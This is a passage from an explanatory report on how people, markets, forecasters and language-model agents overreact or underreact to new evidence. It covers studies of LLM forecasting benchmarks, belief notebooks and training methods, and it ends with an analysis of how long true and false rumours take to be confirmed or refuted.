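Time to the outcome was a proxy for the strength of the news. A day's trading, for instance, gives little information about where the index will be in three months but a great deal about where it will be tomorrow. If the model is right, beliefs should move too much when the outcome is far off and too little when it is near.

In all five sports, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty early in the game and dropped below it later, though in hockey this pattern did not hold in the final period. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to when the fans in the experiment switched. For S&P 500 options it came about ten trading days before expiry. Before that, the market's probabilities kept moving back and forth while uncertainty barely fell.

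The researchers also measured how belief movement varied with the fall in uncertainty as the outcome approached. If beliefs are rational, one extra unit of uncertainty reduction should bring one extra unit of movement. It brought 0.81 to 0.95 units in the sports markets and 0.68 in the options market, or 0.73 after adjusting for investors' risk aversion.

Averages over whole events can hide this pattern. Augenblick and Rabin had found movement and uncertainty reduction nearly equal in Betfair data, which suggested that the bettors were close to rational. But the same market shows early overreaction and late underreaction when it is split by time, and the two largely offset each other. So an operator testing a news agent should score its responses to early and late reports separately.

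The market evidence is less direct than the experimental evidence because prices reflect how much money traders have and their attitudes to risk, as well as their beliefs. Base-rate neglect can also make prices move too much. But four very different settings show the same switch between overreaction and underreaction, and in the experiments the researchers could measure each signal's strength themselves.

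### Exceptions to the pattern

People can overreact to strong signals as well as weak ones. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, point out that the strength of evidence usually depends on several features, and that people pay more attention to some than to others. Neglecting one feature leads people to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If they neglect several, they can respond too much to the feature they do notice, whether the signal is weak or strong.

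*Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (2025), an earlier version of their work, describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a company was good or bad from a month's profit. A surprisingly high profit is evidence of a good company, but weaker evidence if profits are persistent, meaning much of each month's result carries over from the month before. Participants gave the size of the surprise about half the attention it deserved and gave persistence almost none. When persistence is high, neglecting it can cause overreaction that grows with the size of the surprise.

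The strength of repeated news reports likewise depends on both their number and how far they copied one another. A reader who counts the ten articles in the earlier example, but neglects that nine were probably copies, will overreact enormously. The simple rule predicts underreaction, because the articles' combined likelihood ratio was about 7, well above the 1.8 at which the card players began to underreact. An agent therefore has to check every feature that determines a report's strength before it can tell which error is likely.

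Whether people overreact or underreact also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), in *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, gave people the same signals and asked them either to infer the underlying state or to forecast future outcomes. People underreacted when they inferred and overreacted when they forecast, largely because they used different mental shortcuts for the two tasks. Someone who reads a poor company report might therefore update too little about whether the company is in trouble and too much about its next results.

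### Why accurate forecasters make small revisions

Forecasting tournaments show how people revise beliefs about real events over weeks and months. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) covers 515 forecasters who answered 481 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time. They made an average of two forecasts per question, including the first, and the average revision moved the probability by 20 percentage points.

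The researchers measured each person's habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other half. They grouped the forecasters by whether they revised more or less often than the median and by whether their revisions were larger or smaller. Their version of the Brier score is twice the usual one, so a forecaster who always answers 0.5 on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Typical revisions | Brier score |
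|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, showed the same habits more strongly. After joining that group, they made 5.1 forecasts per question and revised them by 11 points on average.

Forecasters who made small revisions were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Those who revised often did not start out more accurate, but their last forecasts were considerably better, which suggests that they gained from taking in new information. These findings therefore don't show that an agent should simply make its revisions smaller.

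Atanasov and colleagues checked this by changing the size of forecasters' revisions after the fact. Shrinking everyone's revisions by up to 30% made the Brier scores of their last forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging the revisions by 20 to 30% improved the scores by only 0.3%. The last forecasts of people who made small revisions scored about 30% better than those of people who made large ones (0.22 against 0.29 on average), so most of that advantage came from something other than the size of the revisions.

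In a randomised part of the tournament, about half the forecasters took an hour of training in using base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts. Training improved accuracy by roughly 8 to 10% and made revisions 12% smaller. The researchers attribute 29% of the improvement to the smaller revisions. That share is less certain than the effect of training itself, because the tournament randomised training but not the size of revisions. Training in base rates could have improved first forecasts and so made large corrections unnecessary.

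The study also gives seemingly conflicting evidence about which error is more common. The altered forecasts suggest slight underreaction, since 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, but the movement test suggests overreaction, especially among people who made large revisions. This may be because the altered forecasts were scored only at the end, when the news tends to be strong, while the movement test counts every revision from the start. Early overreaction and late underreaction would produce both results, although the study did not test this.

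Many of the questions also concerned slow developments, and of those that could end in either change or the status quo, 77% ended in the status quo. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to areas where single events often change everything, such as sport or drug trials. Breaking news often reports such events. An agent that has read only rumours of a resignation may need to jump from 0.40 to 0.99 when the minister confirms it on camera, because smaller steps would leave its forecast too low.

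### Early hints and decisive confirmation

The first hour of a story usually brings weak evidence, such as an unexplained motorcade, a cancelled press conference or an anonymous post. Readers can see which conclusion each piece of evidence supports but have little idea how strongly, which makes overreaction likely. A court filing or an official statement later in the day is much stronger evidence, and readers are then likely to change their beliefs too little.

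For a sense of scale, the curve from the first card experiment can be applied to two readers who each start with a 0.10 probability that the minister has resigned. One sees ten independent hints, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and the other sees a single strong report with a ratio of 20.

| Evidence | Correct belief | Belief implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weak hints | 0.41 | 0.55 |
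| One strong report | 0.69 | 0.46 |

The reader with only hints ends up more convinced than the reader with the strong report, although it should be the other way round. The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of the hints, because Augenblick and colleagues found that people react less to several signals than to one signal of the same total strength. They also found suggestive evidence that when participants could pay to see more cards, they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

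Telling an agent to be cautious in general would reduce its overreaction to hints but worsen its underreaction to confirmation, and telling it to react quickly would do the opposite. An agent does better to estimate a likelihood ratio for each report before it revises its belief. If motorcades pass the ministry nearly every day, another one should hardly change the agent's belief about a resignation, but the agent should accept the resignation as soon as it has verified a signed statement.

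## How language models revise their beliefs

Tests of language models have found both overreaction and underreaction to new evidence. Part of the disagreement comes from the models' behavior, because they respond differently to the first observation than to the tenth. The rest comes from studies defining the correct revision differently.

### Overreaction to fresh data

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on finding the best recipe for a chemical or biological product using few experiments. In one task, a recipe combined a base, a solvent, a temperature and two other choices, which gave 1,728 possible recipes. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed five experiments and then saw the results.

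After each round, a second model read the first model's written reasoning and estimated the probability the first model gave to each ingredient being part of the best recipe. The researchers then checked for excess movement and for revisions that were predictable from the earlier belief. They measured predictability as *Martingale Score* (2025) does, by the slope of the line that relates each revision to the belief before it. A rational agent's slope is zero. If beliefs average 0.50 and the slope is −0.2, an agent at 0.80 falls by 0.06 on average at its next revision and an agent at 0.20 rises by 0.06, which means both had moved too far. A positive slope is called entrenchment, because high beliefs tend to rise further.

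Noise in the measured beliefs adds to movement and also pushes the slope below zero, so a rational agent can seem to overreact on both tests. For the slope, Akke and colleagues corrected this by using the belief measured one round earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the current revision. For movement, they estimated the noise from how far successive changes cancelled out, then subtracted it. They tried both corrections on a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly:

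| Simulated rational agent, measured with noise | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Excess movement | 0.024 | −0.001 |

After the corrections, all five language models still overreacted in all six sets of experiments that measured beliefs. The first revision was about three times as large as the later ones, which were closer to rational. Real overreaction also makes successive changes cancel out, so the correction for movement probably removed some of that overreaction.

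Chemical knowledge does not explain the overreaction, which was similar when the researchers replaced the ingredients' names with generic labels and when they presented the task as a puzzle about cars, animals and trees. A bigger worry is that the second model may have exaggerated the beliefs it read, since the probabilities it reported were overconfident, and the noise correction cannot remove a consistent exaggeration. But the researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments each model chose, and those beliefs showed the same overreaction.

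Models make a similar error when they predict the next number in a series. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, 40 past values of a random series and asked for the next two. The model then saw the next value and forecast again. Each value followed the rule

*x*ₜ = *μ* + *ρx*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ,

where *μ* is a constant, *ε* is random noise and *ρ* is the persistence of the series. At *ρ* = 0 the latest value says nothing about the next one, and at *ρ* = 1 every change is permanent.

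The researchers measured overreaction by comparing each forecast revision with the error that followed. When persistence (*ρ*) was 0, the coefficient was −0.456. For every point the model raised its forecast, the outcome fell short by an extra 0.456 points on average, so nearly half of each revision was unwarranted. Overreaction was smaller at *ρ* = 1, where the coefficient was −0.260. People in the original experiment also overreacted most when persistence was lowest.

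Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on about 30,000 examples with the correct forecasts, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. On new series, the coefficients shrank to between −0.073 and −0.027, too small to distinguish from zero. In earlier work, instructing models to be rational had done little to stop them from extrapolating stock returns. Fine-tuning stopped Qwen3-32B from doing so, changing its weight on a stock's latest monthly return from 0.394 to −0.120 in data from after the training period. The method requires either a known correct forecast or a large supply of past outcomes, and a news agent's operator would usually have only the outcomes.

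Larger models may not need the correction. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a similar forecasting task run on models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if the series were more persistent than it was, while larger models from the same companies came close to the true persistence.

### Underreaction in long interactions

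Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that language models make smaller revisions to their beliefs as evidence accumulates. In one of their games, a model played repeatedly against an opponent of one of two types, and the prompt gave each type's strategy. If one type plays move A 70% of the time and the other plays it 30% of the time, each A should multiply the odds of the first type by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, whether it comes in the second round or the fifteenth.

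The researchers estimated the model's belief from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. They trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict the opponent's type from those numbers. They plotted the change in the logarithm of the odds against the change that Bayes' rule requires. The slope corresponds to *γ* in Grether's formula, so a slope below 1 is conservatism. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope began near 1 and later fell below 1. At a slope of 0.5, an A would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The correlation between actual and correct revisions also fell to less than half its initial value by round 10, and by the third turn in two more complicated games.

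A model that tracked only the share of A moves would behave this way. The tenth move changes a running average much less than the first, although it should change the odds just as much. The study did not test this explanation. An agent that made the same mistake with news would give a late, independent report less weight just because many others came before it.

The models also retained the opponent's first and latest moves more clearly than the moves in between. If an agent with a similar bias reads twenty updates in order, it could give too little weight to a denial in the middle.

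### Underreaction to news

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, ran the test most like reading news. They paired questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news items from the week before a forecaster's comment, making 1,613 pairs. Each model made a forecast once without the news item and once with it, and the researchers compared the difference with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast. The models' forecasts often moved in the same direction as the crowd's, but much less.

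This comparison probably exaggerates the underreaction. The crowd's change reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, while the model saw only one item, so even a perfect reader of that item would usually have moved less. The models were also very small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which hides small revisions.

Larger models also seem cautious compared with a prediction market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes *Prophet Arena*, a live test on questions from the market Kalshi. Every model receives the same news summaries and current market prices. For outcomes that happened, the models usually gave lower probabilities than the market, especially when the market's probability was close to 1. Llama 4 Scout avoided probabilities near 1 the most, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer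 to the market price.

This comparison is biased because it includes only outcomes that happened. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.80 to events that happen 80% of the time will look too cautious if only the events that happened are counted. The full results do not suggest that the models were too cautious overall. On 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the market's 0.187, and its probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely than the market's did.

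Some models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but the market was clearly better in the last hours, as traders took in breaking news. A single search agent built on GPT-4o supplied the news to every model, so the models may have lagged because of what it found rather than how they revised their beliefs. Also, three quarters of the events were in sport, where traders can sometimes bet while watching the game.

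### Several signals at once

News often brings two pieces of evidence together, and they may conflict. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, ran 720 trials in which GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 played a household or the head of a company. The model started from expected growth of 3% in its income or profit. It then received news about its own finances and about national output, each either up 5% or down 5%. GPT-4o's average forecasts as a household were:

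| Personal news | National news | Forecast of income growth |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 7.0% |
| Up | Down | 2.4% |
| Down | Up | 1.3% |
| Down | Down | −5.0% |

Personal news had more effect than national news, which is reasonable when the question is about personal income. Wang and Liu fitted a modified version of the Kalman filter, a standard rule for combining a prior estimate with noisy signals. The ordinary filter adds the effects of the signals, but the fitted one had a negative interaction between them. They conclude that a language model gives each signal less weight when another is present.

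The experiment cannot establish that, because every trial included both signals. The table supports the narrower conclusion that the effect of one signal depended on the other. Switching the personal news from bad to good raised the forecast by about 5.8 points when the national news was good and by 7.3 points when it was bad. When Wang and Liu fine-tuned a small model, this interaction disappeared for households but remained for company heads.

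### Why the results point both ways

Akke and colleagues suggest one reason for the conflicting results. *Martingale Score* found entrenchment when models forecast real events or reviewed academic papers. In those tasks, Akke and colleagues argue, the models knew a lot about the subject and reasoned at length without receiving new data. Overreaction appeared when data kept arriving. The same agent could therefore become too confident by thinking repeatedly about one article, then change its probability too much after reading the next. Keeping the probability the same until new evidence arrives would prevent the first error, and it also limits noise.

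In both studies, the models also responded most strongly to the evidence they saw first. Their revisions were largest at the start of the chemistry tasks and shrank as the games went on. The studies differ on whether the early revisions were too large or about right. Responding most strongly to early evidence is a problem with breaking news, because the first reports are often the least reliable.

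The evidence for underreaction to real news is weaker than the evidence for overreaction to numerical data, because its benchmarks are less reliable. The number-series and game experiments have exact correct answers, and the chemistry study tests for a property that any rational agent's beliefs must have. The Metaculus and Kalshi comparisons rely on human forecasts, which may reflect other information.

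### Agents that return to a question

The Forecast-Dojo collection lets an agent research the same question on several past dates. The questions come from the prediction market Polymarket, and on each date the agent can search only articles published by then. Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 events from March to May 2026, none of which could have been in the models' training data. Each model made forecasts without tools, then with tools for searching, reading and calculating. In a third condition, it also had a *belief notebook* to use on the next date, where it recorded its current probability, the evidence for it and any open questions.

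Most of the questions had more than two possible answers, and the Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors over all the possible answers. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the answers scores 0.771. The table shows six of the 12 models.

| Forecaster | No tools | Tools | Tools and notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 0.571 |
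| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 0.605 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.762 | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 | 0.666 |
| Market | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Tools improved the scores of all 12 models, and forecasts made with tools got better as news accumulated. With tools but no notebook, the average score (lower is better) fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without tools, it stayed near 0.769. Most of the improvement came when there was a lot of new evidence. Between consecutive dates, the score fell by 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least.

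Models' improvement over an event correlated more strongly with the amount of newly dated evidence they wrote in their notebooks (0.74) than with the number of searches they ran (0.31). These correlations are rough because they come from only 12 models, but they suggest that an operator should check whether an agent picks out new facts rather than how many searches it runs.

The market improved much faster, from 0.597 to 0.438, so its lead over the average model more than doubled, from 0.073 to 0.168. Traders may have had information that was missing from the archive. Otherwise, the agents either missed late news or changed their beliefs too little when they found it.

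The notebook saved money without reliably improving forecasts. It cut the cost per forecast for all five proprietary models, by a median of 24%, and saved most when little had happened since the last date. For GPT-5.5, the cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90. Scores improved for six of the 12 models and worsened for the other six. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's best score of 0.546 reflects little improvement in judgement. With the notebook, the model gave fewer unusable answers, which count as even guesses, but its score barely changed on the forecasts that were usable in both conditions.

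An agent without a notebook researches the question again each time and forms a new belief instead of revising its earlier one. This takes more work, but an early mistake cannot carry over. An agent that records its probabilities in a notebook can carry a mistake forward. It can also count an article twice if the article has already influenced the recorded probability and then turns up in a new search. The notebook should therefore list the articles behind each probability so that the agent can recognise them.

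### The information gap and the reporting gap

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's losses from failing to find news from its losses from misjudging the news it found. The paper compares three probabilities: the best possible forecast from everything in the archive at the time, the best possible forecast from what the agent found, and the forecast the agent gave. The *information gap* is the loss in expected score between the first and second, and the *reporting gap* is the loss between the second and third. Averaged over many cases, the two gaps add up to the agent's total avoidable loss.

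In the finance minister example, scored with the ordinary Brier score for yes-or-no questions, an agent that has read only the newspaper's report should forecast 0.40. If the archive also contains a ministry statement that settles the question, an agent that found it could score 0, while one that missed it and forecast 0.40 would score 0.24 on average. The information gap is therefore 0.24. If the agent that missed the statement also overreacts to the newspaper and forecasts 0.60, it loses another (0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.04 on average, which is the reporting gap. Overreaction and underreaction affect only the reporting gap, so perfect revision would remove just one seventh of this agent's average loss of 0.28.

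Ye and colleagues trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air to reduce both gaps. The resulting agent, AlphaBet, researched 1,028 past events on several dates each and received a score for every forecast once the outcome was known. From an event that ended in a resignation, for example, the agent learned what to forecast when there were only rumours and what to forecast once there was a report. On the Forecast-Dojo test events, the Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. With training on only one date per event, the score was 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome and 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

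To find out which gap had shrunk, the researchers saved the articles that each version of the model had found. They then had both versions forecast from the same articles, without any further searching:

| Who forecasts | Original model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

AlphaBet's articles improved either version's score by about 0.015, and also helped GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better reporting improved the score by about 0.06, four times as much. But AlphaBet also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so more than half of that gain may come from better starting probabilities. The rest of the gain suggests that AlphaBet learned to make better use of what it read.

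Training a model to narrow one gap can widen the other. OpenForecaster, an earlier method, trains a model on articles that somebody else has selected. After this training, GLM-4.5-Air used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4, and scored 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, which was worse than before.

The training procedure can also cause overconfidence directly. AlphaBet learned by making several attempts at each forecast and being rewarded for the better ones. A common version of this method, which AlphaBet did not use, divides the rewards by how much they vary across the attempts. Suppose the true probability is 0.80 and the attempts cluster around it. A small change in the forecast affects the Brier score four times as much if the event doesn't happen as it does if the event happens. Dividing by the variation removes that difference, so the agent learns too little from the cases where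 the event doesn't happen. According to the researchers' formula, training would then push the forecast towards 0.94. In their experiments, this version made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the agent picked the right outcome, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Stated probabilities and behaviour

Nearly all these studies measure the beliefs a model states, but its actions may reflect different ones. In the chemistry study, a second model read the first model's reasoning to identify its beliefs, and these had a correlation of 0.76 with the beliefs inferred from its choices. This is high, but the reasoning often revealed the choices, which may have raised the correlation. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* avoids that problem by asking for the probability and the action in separate conversations. In four sets of medical cases,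 the models' decisions contained information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out, but the difference was small for the strongest models.

Sobotka and colleagues found a larger difference in open-weight models without extended reasoning. Beliefs estimated from the models' activations were more accurate than stated ones in four of five comparisons. Both kinds of belief were often accurate enough for the models to play better than they did. In about 95% of the repeated games, choosing the best move for the belief estimated from the activations would have earned more than the model's own play. The same was true of the stated beliefs.

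A news agent's operator can guard against such a mismatch by having ordinary software compare the stated probability with a threshold before the agent sends anything. The stated probability then determines whether the agent acts, and the operator can check its accuracy against outcomes.

### From numbers to news

Experiments that supply the probabilities test only part of what a news agent does. In the games, the prompt includes how often each type of opponent plays each move, so the model can calculate the likelihood ratio by simple division. A news article comes with no such figures. Shao and colleagues found that the strongest models already do the arithmetic almost perfectly, so an agent built on one is more likely to misjudge how strong a report is as evidence than to apply Bayes' rule wrongly.

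Forecast-Dojo uses real articles, but it leaves out much of what makes breaking news difficult. It excludes near-duplicate articles and questions with too little coverage for an informed forecast. Every forecast date is at least two days before the market closed, and an event usually has only three to five dates. The results are therefore a good guide to how models follow a story over weeks, but a poor guide to how they would handle the first three reports of an explosion.

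An operator can measure how an agent revises its beliefs as a story develops by saving reports as they appear, replaying them to the agent in order, and recording its probability after each one. A few hundred stories with known outcomes would be enough to see whether the agent changes its probability too much after the first report and too little after the confirmation. Giving the agent the same report in two separate conversations would show how much of the change is noise.

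## How long rumours take to settle, and what silence tells the agent

In the finance minister example, an agent that checked the newspaper and found no report lowered its probability of a resignation from 0.10 to 0.047, because the newspaper would probably have reported a real one. The same reasoning applies to rumours. If a rumour is true, somebody will usually confirm it, so an agent that keeps finding no confirmation should become more doubtful as the hours pass. How much more doubtful depends on how long true and false rumours take to *settle*, meaning how long public evidence takes to confirm or refute them.

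### Rumours from nine news events

*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) measured both times. Journalists on the research team followed nine news events on Twitter in 2014 and 2015, including the siege of a Sydney café, the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings crash in the Alps. They picked out widely retweeted posts that introduced a rumour. After the facts had come out, they marked each rumour as true, false or still unverified and, where possible, identified the tweet that settled it. The analysis covers 4,842 tweets in a random sample of 330 threads, each consisting of a rumour and its replies.

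The median true rumour settled about 2 hours after its first tweet, and the median false one after more than 14 hours. The vast majority of true rumours settled within five hours, while many false ones were still unresolved after ten. Zubiaga and colleagues point out that it is harder to prove a claim false than true. A minister's office can confirm a resignation in one sentence, but it may take a long search to show that no second gunman was in a building.

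Of the 330 rumour threads, 159 proved true, 68 proved false and 103 remained unverified. Even among the 227 with a known answer, the journalists found a tweet that settled the rumour for only 129. The rest may have settled outside Twitter or after the data collection ended, so the medians are probably too short. Those 129 threads also came from only 41 stories, and threads about the same story share a settling tweet, so the large gap between 2 and 14 hours rests on much less evidence than 129 separate rumours would provide.

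The reaction on Twitter was a poor guide to which rumours were true. Posts that supported an unresolved rumour drew by far the most retweets, mostly in the first 20 minutes. Replies leaned towards support whether the rumour was true or false. On a scale where a positive score means more support than doubt, the median was 0.16 for true rumours and 0.07 for false ones. While the rumours were unresolved, the typical share of tweets offering evidence such as a link, picture or quotation was 89% for false rumours and 85% for true ones.

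A user's reputation did not distinguish true rumours from false ones either. The researchers ranked users by their ratio of followers to accounts followed, and 38 of the top 42 were news organisations. High-ranking users tended to support rumours regardless of their truth, to write with certainty and to cite an outside source. News organisations thus passed on rumours that later proved false, and their posts looked well sourced. This supports the earlier warning about relying on an outlet's ordinary record in the first hour.

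### An illustration of the inference

A simple model illustrates how an agent can use these times to treat silence as evidence, though its numbers are too neat to use directly. Suppose settling times are exponentially distributed for true rumours and for false ones, so that within each group a rumour's age doesn't affect its chance of settling in the next hour. Half of the open true rumours settle every 2 hours, and half of the open false ones every 14 hours. The prior probability that a rumour is true is 0.70, which matches the 159 true threads among the 227 with a known answer.

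After *t* hours, a true rumour is still open with probability 2^(−*t*/2) and a false one with probability 2^(−*t*/14). The likelihood ratio of silence is the first divided by the second:

2^(−*t*/2) / 2^(−*t*/14) = 2^(−3*t*/7).

Bayes' rule then gives

posterior odds = (0.70/0.30) × 2^(−3*t*/7).

At 6 hours, a true rumour is still open with probability 2^(−3) = 0.125 and a false one with probability 2^(−3/7) = 0.743. The likelihood ratio is 0.125/0.743 = 0.168. Multiplying the prior odds of 2.33 by 0.168 gives odds of 0.39, so the probability that the rumour is true is 0.39/1.39 = 0.28.

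Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 rumours, 700 are true and 300 false. After 6 hours, about 88 of the true ones and 223 of the false ones are still open, so 28% of the open rumours are true.

| Hours without settling | True rumours still open | False rumours still open | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of truth | Probability of truth if 31% never settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
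| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 74% | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 1.6% | 55% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 24 | 0.02% | 30% | 0.0008 | 0.002 | 0.58 |

This steady decline is consistent with the martingale property. 35% of all the rumours prove true in the first 2 hours, and the jumps in their probability to 1 balance the falls in probability for the rest.

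How far the probability falls depends on the rumour's age, however often the agent checks. The first 15 minutes of silence lower it from 0.70 to 0.68, and 24 checks, one every 15 minutes, lower it by the same total as a single check at 6 hours. The earlier advice to leave a probability alone when a search finds nothing new doesn't apply if a true rumour would probably have been confirmed by now, because the lack of confirmation is then evidence that the rumour is false. The agent should calculate the change from the rumour's age instead of forming a fresh impression at each check.

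The waiting time also starts at the first post, which may be long before the agent hears of the rumour. In this example, an agent that first hears of a rumour when it is six hours old and still unresolved should go straight to 0.28.

### Rumours that never settle

The model assumes that every rumour settles eventually, but 103 of the 330 threads, or 31%, never did. The last column of the table allows for this by supposing that 31% of true rumours and 31% of false ones stay open forever. The probability that a true rumour is still open becomes

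0.31 + 0.69 × 2^(−*t*/2),

with 14 in place of 2 for a false one. The other columns describe the rumours that do settle.

After 12 hours of silence, the probability of truth is 0.52 instead of 0.06. It is lowest after about 9 hours, then climbs back towards 0.70 because the rumours still open are increasingly those that would never have settled either way. Nobody knows whether real rumours behave like this, since the truth about the 103 unresolved rumours never came out. If most of them were false, a long silence would still be evidence against a rumour. But an agent that doesn't know whether anyone will ever settle a question has no grounds for going as low as 0.06.

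The same arithmetic applies to an agent whose searches miss 31% of the confirmations and denials that exist. Such misses are realistic, because failing to find a relevant page was the most common cause of wrong answers in the Stanford audit. Before treating silence as evidence, an agent should search separately for a confirmation and for a denial, in the language of the place where the event reportedly happened.

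### When silence means little

Silence is evidence against a rumour only if a true rumour would have been settled sooner than a false one, which may not be the case in a closed country. One of the nine events was Vladimir Putin's ten-day absence from public view in March 2015, which set off rumours of illness, death and a palace coup. He reappeared on the eleventh day and denied that he had been ill. But the Kremlin could probably have hidden a real illness for ten days, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence that he was well.

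Obscure events raise a similar problem. For the largest events, Zubiaga and colleagues considered only posts with at least 100 retweets, so their rumours had large audiences and reporters looking into them. A rumour about a mayor in a town without a newspaper may stay unresolved for weeks, whether or not it is true.

Even prominent claims can go unchecked. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, searched Google for formal fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections and found them for only 63 (47%). Coverage depended heavily on the subject. Fact-checkers addressed all nine rumours about statistically improbable results but only 6 of the 32 about people being prevented from voting. An agent can therefore learn something from the absence of a fact-check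 on the first kind of rumour, but almost nothing from its absence on the second. Local news reports may have settled some of the rumours that had no fact-check, since the researchers counted only pages labelled as fact-checks.

Some rumours include a deadline by which they will prove true or false. One day in November 2014, a rumour spread that the singer Prince would play a secret show in Toronto that night. Silence in the afternoon meant little, because a secret show wouldn't be announced, but by the next morning no concert had taken place, which showed the rumour was false. An exponential curve doesn't account for such deadlines, so the agent has to look for them in the claim itself.

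Silence can even be evidence for a rumour if a false version would be easy to refute. United Airlines' denial of the 2008 bankruptcy story reached Bloomberg's readers 23 minutes after the story did. If the airline had said nothing all day, its silence would have been a reason to take the story more seriously. If the two medians in the illustration were swapped, so that false rumours took 2 hours and true ones 14, then 6 hours of silence would raise the probability of truth from 0.70 to 0.93. An agent should therefore ask who could confirm or refute the claim, and how soon they would likely do so.

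### What other studies measured

Other researchers have timed corrections, but they measure between different events. In their study of a misinformation tracker called *Hoaxy*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) compared how often Twitter users shared links to 71 fake-news sites and to six fact-checking sites. They shifted one series in time against the other and found that the rises and falls matched best when fact-checking lagged by 13 hours. This is the lag between total sharing of each kind of link, not the typical time between a false claim and its fact-check. A particular claim could wait days for a fact-check or never get one.

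The newest data come from Community Notes, the system that X (formerly Twitter) uses to add context to misleading posts. A volunteer or an AI program proposes a note, and other volunteers rate it. X displays the note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) estimates that, on top of the time needed to write and rate a note, X takes roughly 20 minutes to send new ratings to the scoring program and holds the note for 45 minutes before displaying it.

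Two large studies timed the whole process. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from a post to the display of its note. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) measured the time to the post's first helpful note.

| Study | Period | Clock starts | Clock stops | Delay |
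|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubiaga and colleagues | 2014–2015 | First tweet of a rumour | Tweet that settles it | Median 2 hours if true, over 14 if false |
| Shao and colleagues, *Hoaxy* | October 2015 to January 2016 | Sharing of fake-news links | Sharing of fact-checking links | 13 hours between the two totals |
| Wack and colleagues | Autumn 2022 | First post of a rumour | Publication of a fact-check | Median 4 days |
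| Chuai and colleagues | October 2022 to June 2024 | A misleading post | Display of its note | Median 18.1 hours, mean 62.9 |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | January 2023 to May 2025 | A post | First helpful note | Median 15.3 hours, mean 65.7 |

The means for Community Notes are far above the medians because some notes arrive very late. Laprevotte cites a shorter average of 26 hours from an earlier study, so the mean probably depends heavily on which notes a researcher includes. By any of these figures, an agent that reads a misleading post when it is most popular will usually see it without a note. Chuai and colleagues found that posts that eventually displayed a note took an average of 6.25 hours to receive half the reposts they got in their first 36 hours.

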